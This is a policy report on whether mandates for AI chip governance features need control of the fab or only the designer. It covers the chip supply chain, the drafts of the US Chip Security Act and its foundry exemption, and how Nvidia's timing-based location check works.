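# Whether mandating governance features on AI chips requires control of the fab or only of the chip designer

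## How an AI chip is made and where a governance feature enters

A governance feature on an AI chip lets an outside party verify or limit where the chip is or what its holder uses it for. The feature can be in the chip itself, its firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip), or its software. Interest in such features comes mainly from export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China and several other countries, but smugglers still move chips there through third countries. Smuggling a chip would be harder if officials could check its location remotely. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check.

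The firms that design most of these chips do not make them. A designer specifies a chip's circuits and usually its firmware. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a foundry is a firm that runs fabs for outside designers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is "fabless", meaning it owns no factory. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists outside suppliers for every phase of manufacture, with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC first among those that produce its wafers. A government that wants a feature in every chip must therefore decide whether an order to Nvidia is enough or whether it also needs some control over the fab. The answer depends on whom the law must bind and who must be honest for the feature to be trustworthy.

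### From circuit description to export

Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models) is a convenient example because much of its path from design to finished product is public.

Nvidia's engineers write the circuits in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. Design software turns the code into a netlist, a list of components and connections, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern for each layer of the chip. The designer can add or leave out anything at this stage, and the vendors of the design software and of the ready-made circuit blocks that designers license can do the same to a lesser degree. Nvidia can simulate and review its own work, but it is harder for an outsider to confirm that the layout matches the code, even with both in hand. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International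 Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores running in parallel for a single modern design, and warn that a second run may not reproduce the first.

The designer sends the layout to the foundry as a data file. The foundry or a specialist supplier uses it to make the masks, patterned plates that each transfer one layer of the circuit onto the wafer. Before the masks are made, foundry engineers edit the file to correct shapes for optical distortion and fill empty areas with dummy metal. The masks therefore never match the designer's file exactly, and someone could hide a malicious change to the circuit, called a hardware Trojan, among the legitimate edits. Nvidia does not hold the masks, so it would have to look for a Trojan in the finished chips.

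TSMC then builds up the circuit on wafers, layer by layer. It now produces Blackwell wafers in volume near Phoenix, Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Staff at the fab could swap a mask or alter a process step. The designer can check a finished chip against the layout by "delayering" it, which means stripping off the layers one at a time and imaging each under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so nobody will do it to more than a sample.

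Sampling works fairly well against a changed mask, because the mask prints the same change on every die it exposes (a die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip). It works much less well against changes to a few units. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered, a random sample of *n* includes at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With one altered chip in a hundred, a sample of 100 gives about a 63% chance, and reaching 95% requires destroying roughly 300 chips.

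Wafer test comes next. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die while a machine runs the designer's test patterns. The test site, where staff check and configure finished wafers or packaged chips and often load their keys, may belong to the foundry or to a separate contractor. Staff there can set fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that permanently store a key, an identity or a setting. Most fuse settings are routine, such as switching off a faulty core. A dishonest operator could leave a debugging port open, or record good dies as scrap and sell them. The designer can read back many of the fuses and check the counts of good and rejected dies against the number of wafers, but the test site supplies most of the records for that check.

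Packaging joins a Blackwell GPU's two large compute dies and eight stacks of memory on a silicon base, the interposer, using a TSMC process called CoWoS. As of mid-2026 all of TSMC's capacity for this was in Taiwan, so a die made in Arizona travelled some 7,000 miles to be packaged. More firms are joining this step. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* reports that the American foundry will make some interposers as TSMC's subcontractor, in volume from 2028. A packaging firm could substitute a component or slip in an extra one. X-ray images and electrical tests should catch crude substitutions, but finding subtle ones would again require taking samples apart.

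The packaged chip then goes through final test. Around this point it is also provisioned, which means it is given its own keys, identity and certificate. Someone who copied a chip's private key here could later use an ordinary computer in any country to impersonate that chip. The designer would not notice, because the original chip would still work perfectly. Designers differ in how far they keep keys out of the factory's reach. One way is to pay for final programming and test to be done in secure, isolated rooms at a subcontractor. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon recalls calculating in 2020 that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon dropped the idea. The added expense would matter much less for AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the price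 of a complete Blackwell system at $4 million, or very roughly $55,000 for each of its 72 GPUs, so even a few hundred dollars more per chip would barely change the price.

Contract manufacturers mount the GPUs on boards and the boards in servers. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Texas plant of the Taiwanese firm Wistron that is scaling up to tens of thousands of boards a month. An assembler could load different firmware, attach unwanted parts or divert chips to another buyer. The designer can guard against at least the first of these remotely. The chip's root of trust, the small circuit and code on which its other security checks depend, normally lets firmware load only if the designer has signed it. It also supports attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the code it is running, which a remote server compares with reference values. But as Baker and colleagues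 point out, the lowest layer of firmware reports on itself, so a malicious version can falsely report that it is genuine, and exposing it may require physically inspecting the memory that holds it.

The last step is export. The exporter may be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor, and for many destinations it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A licence can set conditions on the physical chips. In February 2026 the US government allowed small shipments of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to specific customers in China, and Nvidia reports that those chips must first be inspected in the United States. The government can therefore inspect the chips without access to the fab, although an inspector at a warehouse can confirm their model and number far more easily than what is in the silicon. Tao Burga of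 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that once chips have left port there is "really no way to locate" them, and in-person inspections rarely happen.

### What different features need

Some governance features need only new software or firmware on existing chips. Location verification, or checking where a chip is, most often works by timing. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. A chip that already has a private key and a root of trust can do this after an update. Another candidate is usage counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys twenty mechanisms and notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already counts arithmetic operations and data traffic. He considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile user,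 since they exist for debugging and firmware can reach them. Features of this kind require the designer's cooperation, because the chip will not normally load code without the designer's signature, but not the fab's, because the chip has already been made.

Other features depend on keys or fuses that someone sets when the chip is tested. For its proof of origin feature, for example, Infineon puts a cryptographic key into each chip at the factory, which the buyer can use to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it along the way. If the design already includes the circuits that read the key, the designer can introduce such a feature with the next batch of chips rather than the next generation. But staff at the test site must set the key on every chip, and one careless or corrupt operator can undo the feature on individual chips that random sampling may well miss.

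The most ambitious proposals need new circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, under which a chip would perform operations only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. Ansari summarises a version worked out by James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each counts down a usage allowance and controls whether an essential piece of logic can run. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The public key that validates licences is stored in memory whose contents the mask pattern fixes. That protects the key from the chip's holder, but someone at the foundry who added a second key to the pattern could issue their own licences.

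Ansari cites an estimate that new circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. The circuits do not always have to be on the AI chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that technicians could fit such a device after fabrication, even in a data centre, given temporary physical access to the chips. The extra processor can be much slower than the AI chip it guards, so more fabs could make it.

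Logic locking requires the designer to add circuits that make the chip work correctly only after someone loads a secret key, at the test stage or later.

### Legal reach and assurance

Legal reach means whom a state can order and punish. Assurance means reason to believe that the feature is in the chip and that nobody has altered it.

Jurisdiction over the designer gives a government much of the legal reach it needs. Nvidia, for example, is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California. If Congress orders it to include a location circuit, Nvidia adds the circuit to its chip design and sends the design file to TSMC, which manufactures the chip under an ordinary commercial contract. TSMC need not be named in the statute or know what the circuit is for.

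This works only for designers that the state can regulate, and the US government cannot tell Huawei what to put in the AI chips it designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that on-chip location reporting would require coordinated design across many companies, and that rules for newly made chips can use bottlenecks in the supply chain. TSMC is one such bottleneck. Its Arizona plants alone make chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, and a government with authority over the foundry could forbid it to make any AI chip without the feature, whoever designed it. The foundry would then have to judge from a layout file whether the feature was present and worked, which foundries do not normally do.

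Assurance can fail even when every firm the law can reach obeys it. The fab may alter a sound design, or it may accurately manufacture a design that already contains a back door. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip's root of trust may be a decoy, with no real connection to the parts it should control. Fines on Nvidia may deter some of this, but they won't reassure a buyer in Beijing who suspects Nvidia of working with the US government.

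Control of a fab can mean owning it, having legal authority over it, or having a right to inspect it. TSMC owns the Arizona plants. The United States has legal authority over them because they are on its soil, and it helped pay for them. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) puts TSMC's total pledge for American chipmaking at $265 billion, with some federal support under the CHIPS and Science Act. Neither legal authority nor funding by itself gives a government engineer permission to enter a plant and examine masks. Conversely, a treaty inspector or a customer with contractual audit rights may be able to enter a fab without owning it or having legal authority over it.

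A designer can buy this kind of contractual influence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reports that Nvidia is prepaying the packaging firm Amkor for new packaging and testing capacity in Arizona. A customer that large is well placed to demand secure rooms and audits. Nvidia also relies on suppliers with International Organization for Standardization certificates for fabrication, quality control and testing, but an employee at a certified plant could still copy keys. Exercising a right to inspect a plant probably gives more assurance than owning it.

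### Four possible adversaries

How much inspection a feature needs depends on who might want to defeat it.

- **The chip's holder** has the chip in hand, often for years, and can open it, feed it false network signals or attack its firmware. The fab can be entirely honest and the problem remains. The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location check on existing chips are aimed at this adversary, and so are the usage limits that designers have imposed on their own products.
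- **The designer** can leave the feature out, weaken it or sign firmware that switches it off. Hardware security research often assumes an untrusted manufacturer or test company and less often an untrusted designer, as Baker and colleagues remark. Custom AI chips raise the problem because several firms share the design work. Huawei's chips at TSMC raise it in another form, since there the foundry had to worry about who stood behind the design.
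- **An insider at the fab or test site** can alter circuits, copy keys or make extra chips. Hardware roots of trust have to withstand this person as well as the holder. Logic locking and the experiments on circuits altered at the foundry deal mainly with the manufacturing side.
- **The state where the fab stands** can compel the foundry to cooperate and keep quiet about it, with far more people and money than a lone insider has. US government control of manufacture and testing is largely a response to this possibility, and to insiders. Chips that rival states must both trust are the hardest case, because each side may suspect the designer and the fab's host state at once, while the holder may itself be a government.

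Ansari sorts attackers by resources, from commercial firms through well-funded non-state groups to nation states. He argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because it is unrealistic to expect hardware that no state could tamper with. But seals only work if someone inspects them, and a holder who has smuggled a chip abroad will not submit it for inspection.

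## The US Chip Security Act and whom it binds

The Chip Security Act would require the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, to block exports of advanced AI chips unless there is some way to check that nobody has smuggled them to China or another barred destination. It is an export law, so its main requirement applies when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad, not when someone designs or makes it. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but they had not yet released the final wording. A full text from June 2026 exempts foundries from the requirement to secure chips unless they also design the chips.

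### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced an almost identical House bill of the same name a week later. Both would have given the Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported or moved between or within foreign countries. Holders of export licences would also have had to tell BIS promptly of credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

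A more ambitious second stage would have had the Secretary study additional mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is running) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, presumably by slowing or disabling them. The Secretary would then have had two more years to require whatever seemed appropriate. The original bill did not mention foundries, but it could have led to new silicon, because the total of three years is within the range that Ansari cites for developing new circuits.

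The 15 July draft replacement for the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required much less of the hardware. It set a deadline of one year instead of 180 days and dropped the studies of workloads and of modifying smuggled chips. It added a list of acceptable mechanisms, an exemption for foundries and a statement that the Secretary need not require kill switches. Huizenga's amendment that August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) kept the one-year deadline.

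On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Huizenga then offered a longer version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
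|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| What the mechanism must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Further mechanisms later | Secretary must require those found appropriate | Secretary must require those found appropriate | Secretary may require them |
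| Location checks that need new hardware | Not excluded | No duty to mandate a "hardware-based" check | No duty to mandate a check that needs physical changes to hardware |
| Foundries that do not design the chip | Not mentioned | Exempt from all the Act's requirements | Exempt from the mechanism requirements |
| Who must supply information for the government's record of chips | Licence holders | Licence holders | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export, among others |

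### What would count as compliance

The term "chip security mechanism" suggests a circuit, but the June definition is much wider. An exporter could rely on any of these, if the Secretary accepts it:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable;
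- "ping-based" location verification, which is the method of timing a chip's signed replies to a server at a known place;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

"Attestation" in this list means a statement by a company, not by a chip. A US company that attests for its chips must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over their operation, repair and disposal.

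Audits and company attestations require nothing on the chip. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could comply by keeping a good inventory and attesting to it. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and parties, and so could accept that company's attestation but require pings from a small local operator's chips.

The June text also requires less of the mechanism than the 2025 bills did, because it only has to detect whether a chip is in a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others that the Secretary adds. Moving a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without permission might still break the terms of its licence, but the mechanism would not have to detect the move. This suits timing methods, since a fast enough reply can rule out China without showing exactly where the chip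 is.

The Act covers chips that existing export rules list as advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes central processing units and chips whose main function is to route network traffic. The June text does not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

All the main versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so the Secretary cannot base it on a circuit that nobody has built yet. It is disputed whether pings already meet that standard, and an industry group that includes Nvidia has called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Under the June text, the requirement must also be consistent with the recommendations that the Secretary sends Congress after 210 days. A Secretary who doubted pings could recommend audits alone, in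 which case no chip would need a governance feature.

Each option depends on someone's honesty. Audits depend on the auditor, company attestations on the firm that operates the data centre, and pings on the designer and the test-site staff who load the keys. The June text sets no standard for how far anyone should trust the chip itself, except that the Secretary must have "significant confidence" in mechanisms outside the named list.

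### The exemptions

The June text ends its requirements with six "rules of construction", which are instructions to officials and courts on how to read a statute. Three of them concern what a mandate can require of the hardware and the firms that make it.

The Secretary need not require anything that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which blocks a chip from working outside a permitted area. Mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity are also exempt. Offline licensing would restrict a chip by design, so it falls within the exemption. Mandating such limits would require a separate law, such as the licensing bill planned by Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act.

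A second exemption, for location checks that need new hardware, is now narrower. Under the July 2025 draft, the Secretary did not have to mandate a "hardware-based" location check. Nvidia could have argued that this covered pings, because a ping relies on a private key stored in the chip. The June 2026 wording exempts only a check that "requires physical changes to hardware", which plainly excludes a software update that uses a key already in the chip.

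An intermediate case is a chip whose design already includes spare fuses for a location key, which staff at the test site only have to set. No one changes the design, the masks or the fab's process, but setting a fuse does physically alter the chip. A designer that wanted to avoid the mandate could argue that this is a physical change to hardware. The Secretary could reply that the fuses were already there and that test staff set fuses on every chip anyway. The Secretary's argument seems stronger, but the text does not settle the question.

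This exemption also covers only location verification. A circuit that made a chip's keys harder to tamper with would not verify location by itself, so it would not qualify even if it needed new masks.

Under the exemption for foundries, the Secretary need not apply the mechanism requirements to a person that fabricates covered chips "unless the person also designs the respective" chips. The word "respective" means officials must look at each product separately, so a firm can be exempt for one chip and not for another. The text does not define "designs", an omission that matters most for custom chips on which several firms share the design work.

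### A power or only a duty?

Each of the six rules begins by providing that nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" do the things listed. Because "direct" means oblige, on a literal reading the Secretary has no duty to impose the requirements on a foundry but might still be free to do so.

There is a good case for the literal reading. Drafters who want to remove a power usually write that the official "may not" use it, or that nothing in the law shall be construed to "authorize" it. Elsewhere in the June text, the Secretary "shall" issue the first requirement and "may" require enhanced mechanisms later. Drafters who chose between those verbs carefully could have used a stronger one for the exemptions.

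The foundry exemption shares its opening words with the last of the six rules, which covers applying the requirements to chips in the United States. If those words leave the matter to the Secretary's discretion, they do so in both rules, and it is hard to believe that the drafters intended that for chips in the United States. An exemption that still let the Secretary regulate foundries would also give them little assurance.

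The Act would probably give the Secretary no new power to require foundries to secure chips, but it would leave existing powers in place. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law, BIS can already decide which exports need a licence and on what conditions, whether a foundry or a designer ships them. One of the six rules preserves "any other enforcement authority" under that law. The June text also repeals nothing in the 2018 law, so BIS's rule-making power would survive even if "enforcement" means only inspecting and punishing, as a foundry could argue.

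A court may never decide the point, because the June text adopts the administrative procedures of the 2018 law, which exempt export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on how courts review federal agencies. A foundry could still claim that the Secretary had acted entirely outside the statute, but such claims rarely succeed. The Secretary's interpretation would probably stand unless Congress objected.

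### What the government could still ask of a foundry

The June text does reach foundries in one way. It lets the Secretary keep a record of where each covered chip is and who is using it, and demand information for that record from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. Under the May 2025 bills, only holders of licences and other export authorisations would have had to answer such demands.

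The drafters seem to have narrowed the foundry exemption to match. In July 2025 it exempted foundries from "any requirements of this Act", which would have included demands for information. By June 2026 it exempted them only from "chip security mechanism requirements". A request for records is not such a requirement, and the power over people involved in "manufacture" would lose much of its meaning if it left out the firms that make the silicon. So TSMC would not have to secure chips but would probably have to answer questions about them.

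A foundry could give the Secretary useful information. It has records of how many wafers it started, how many dies passed and failed, and where it sent them. If its staff load keys or set fuses, it also has records of those steps, and the June text mentions "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" as an example of what the Secretary may request. Officials could compare the foundry's numbers with Nvidia's and with the number of chips that later respond to pings. Like the designer's own checks, this comparison would do little against false scrap records.

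The June text authorizes the Secretary to verify a chip's ownership and location, but only by asking for information. It gives no right to enter a fab, examine masks or take chips apart, so the government has legal authority over the foundry's records but very little assurance about the chips themselves.

The enhanced mechanisms could eventually change this. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary must assess whether to strengthen the first mechanisms, and must repeat the assessment annually for three more years. Each assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering and the cost of defeating them at scale. The Secretary then has two years to require an enhancement. If every assessment opens a new two-year period, the last requirement could come about seven years after enactment, which is long enough to design new circuits and put them into production.

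The exemptions would still apply, so the Secretary would have no duty to require a kill switch or a new location circuit. The Secretary could, however, require tamper-resistant key storage, even if it meant new masks. The foundry exemption would not prevent this, because TSMC would only be making what Nvidia had designed.

The part of the June text that comes closest to addressing whether anyone would check that TSMC had made the chips faithfully is a list of research the Secretary may support where it would speed up the enhancements. The list includes clearer threat models, databases of practices for recording trust and assurance data, and ways to trace materials and data through a product's life. This research could be valuable, but it would not provide for inspections at a fab.

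### Nvidia, TSMC and a firm with its own fabs

The foundry exemption does not cover Nvidia, which has no fabs. But the June text applies the requirement to the product at the point of export and does not order the designer to do anything. It has the Secretary take public comments on which "categories of persons" must comply. These might be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor.

The law does not name Nvidia, but for location pings this makes little practical difference. A server maker cannot add location firmware to an Nvidia GPU without Nvidia's signature. If the Secretary required pings for a region, exporters could ship Nvidia GPUs there only if Nvidia supplied the firmware, and Nvidia would lose those sales if it refused.

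The exporter's identity matters much more with audits. A distributor could hire auditors and keep an inventory with hardly any help from Nvidia, so a mandate that required only audits might leave the chip designer with nothing to do except answer requests for information.

A violation of the Act would count as a violation of the 2018 export-control law. Civil fines under that law can reach twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are a serious threat to companies with assets or staff in the United States, but less so to a smuggler's shell company in a third country, which may no longer exist by the time anyone notices that the chips have stopped responding.

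TSMC would be exempt from the mechanism requirements as the fabricator of Nvidia's chips, wherever the fab is, but its obligations as an exporter are less clear. US law treats TSMC's shipments of dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging as exports. Nobody can ping these dies, because they do not yet have a package, memory or firmware. If the rules counted them as covered products, someone would have to secure them another way, such as by taking inventory at the packaging plant. The exemption suggests that Nvidia would be responsible for this even if TSMC were the exporter. It would help if the Secretary specified this in the rule, since the Act's text does not.

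Chips that TSMC finishes in Taiwan may ship to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law can treat this as a "reexport" and control it, because American technology is used to design and make the chips. The July 2025 draft would have expressly authorised a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods on this basis. The June 2026 text drops that authorisation but refers to all the authorities under the 2018 law, which BIS has already used to issue such rules.

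Intel both designs chips and runs fabs. If it designed a data-centre AI chip, it would have the same obligations as Nvidia, whether it made the chip in its own plant or had TSMC make it. TSMC would be exempt, and so would Intel if it made a similar chip to another company's design. The obligation therefore depends on who designs the chip, not on who owns the fab. The Act does not cover the central processors that Intel is best known for.

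None of this helps with a foreign designer whose chips fall outside US export rules. The June text treats that mainly as a matter of competition. Each year the Secretary must compare foreign AI chips with American ones, and may waive the Act's requirements after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that the mechanisms are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with the foreign chips. The Secretary would have to give Congress a quantitative justification and 30 days' notice, up from seven in the July 2025 draft. If buyers turned to foreign chips without a location check, the remedy would be to drop the check from American chips.

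### Where the bill stands

The Act has had support from both parties throughout, but the defence bill moved slowly. On 14 July 2026 the Senate failed to open debate on its version by 50 votes to 46, over the Iran war and the bill's cost. The next day, a news item in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the Act would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

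Bipartisan pressure for tighter chip controls grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final version. The Trump administration had commented on the measures but had not endorsed them.

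People familiar with the talks told Maggie Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put all three bills in the final defence package. They said he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". Both chambers still had to pass the package and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If it does so again before the end of 2026, and the June deadlines hold, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027.

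Until the leaders release the text, nobody outside the talks can be sure the foundry exemption is still in it. "Minimal changes" could mean changes to the Senate's version, which may differ from Huizenga's June amendment. Still, the exemption was in both the July 2025 and June 2026 drafts. Eastland also describes the final measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is much closer to the June text than to the May 2025 bills.

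Without the exemption, a foundry would have to worry mainly about chips that it exported itself. The Secretary could ask it for the same audit, attestation or ping for those chips as any other exporter, and the foundry would have to go to the designer for a ping. The May 2025 bills had no such exemption, and they put no duty on a firm merely for fabricating a chip. Press reports can give the opposite impression. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which summarises a release from the House select committee on China, says the March version imposes reporting duties on "chip manufacturers", a term that people often use for Nvidia.

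## Nvidia's location check on existing chips

Nvidia can already estimate the location of chips it sells without help from TSMC. Customers install software on servers they already own, and the software works with Nvidia's servers to produce the estimate. An Nvidia official said in 2025 that the software relies partly on timing, the method called "ping-based" in the Chip Security Act. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use the software.

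### How the timing works

Whoever runs the check needs a few landmark servers, computers whose locations are known for certain. Suppose one is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The landmark generates a random number it has never used before (the challenge), records the time and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The landmark records the time again and checks the signature against the chip's certificate. This establishes which chip replied and how long the reply took.

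Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres cannot be more than half of what the signal could cover in that time:

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

A round trip of 10 ms therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

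The limit is usually loose because cables do not run in straight lines, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might therefore reply in 10 ms when 3 ms would be enough in theory, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, because the chip can't sign the challenge's unpredictable random number before it arrives. If a smuggler leaves an ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur to answer the landmark and moves the GPU to Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, the server still has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen for a signature, which adds at least 25 ms. Virtual private networks and other relays also add delay. A smuggler can therefore make a chip in China reply slowly enough that it could be in Argentina, but not quickly enough to prove that it is near Singapore.

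A smuggler could gain a little from a faster link. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip on a perfectly straight radio link could be 1,500 km away and still reply within 10 ms, but Hainan is much farther away than that. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline of how a timed check could work, treats private fibre and satellite links as possible attacks, but expensive ones that other checks might expose.

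More landmarks narrow the area. If a server in Bangkok gets a reply in 14 ms, the chip must also be within 1,400 km of Bangkok. That rules out Jakarta and the part of Borneo inside the Singapore circle, but not Kuala Lumpur.

The outline adds steps to make the measurements more reliable. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and uses only the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal. The landmarks also ping each other across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. A curve drawn so that about 95% of these observations fall below it gives a maximum distance for each delay.

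The curve gives a smaller area than the speed-of-light limit does, but with less certainty. A chip on an unusually direct route could be farther away than the curve allows, and a smuggler could build such a route on purpose. An inspector who only wants to rule out China could use the speed-of-light limit wherever China is far enough away, and use the curve elsewhere.

Taiwan is one of the harder places to check a chip's location. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a signal can cross it and return in only 1.3 ms, and ordinary network delays can vary by more than that. The outline recommends more landmarks near such borders, possibly supplemented by authenticated satellite positioning. It cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. Southeast Asia's networks are different,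 and the outline says accuracy in the countries where chips are allowed still needs testing.

Most GPUs can't run the network protocol by themselves, so the server's central processor has to handle the connection and relay the GPU's signed messages. This is safe as long as the processor cannot copy the GPU's key or use it from a distance without a detectable delay.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's software is called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, when the company had demonstrated the location feature only in private, TRT World described it as an optional update that used the confidential-computing functions of recent GPUs. These functions protect data while the chip processes it and let the chip prove its identity. The software estimated a chip's location partly from the delay in communicating with servers Nvidia ran.

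Most of the tool's functions help operators run their data centres and have nothing to do with smuggling, so operators have their own reasons to want it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* lists tracking spikes in power use, monitoring how busy the chips and their memory are, checking the connections between them and finding hot spots before they cause damage. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the service generally available at no cost in May 2026.

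The software on the server, called an agent, is open source and read-only. It sends the data it reads to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), drawing on a technical post that Nvidia published on 11 May, says the tool supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations. Nvidia had also considered supporting the older Ampere generation, but it is not among those listed.

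The difference between generations matters because a location estimate is of little use without proof of which chip it belongs to. If an agent reports a Hopper chip's serial number without a signature from the chip, a dishonest operator could change the agent to report any number. Nvidia could probably add attestation for Hopper to its tool, since the hardware seems to support it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that modern GPUs can attest to their identity cryptographically. The article also reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s.

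Nvidia moved in two steps from offering the tool to requiring it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported in early November 2026 that computing providers in that region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The tool was still voluntary outside this programme, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

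On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as applying to some of these providers, who would use the tool to verify, for Commerce Department audits, which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a day before Huang was due to answer questions from Congress in private about how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

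According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no deadline and did not say how the tool will verify location during audits. The tool may well use the timing method that the Nvidia official described in 2025. A provider's own statement of its address would be far weaker evidence, so outsiders need to know which one an audit relies on.

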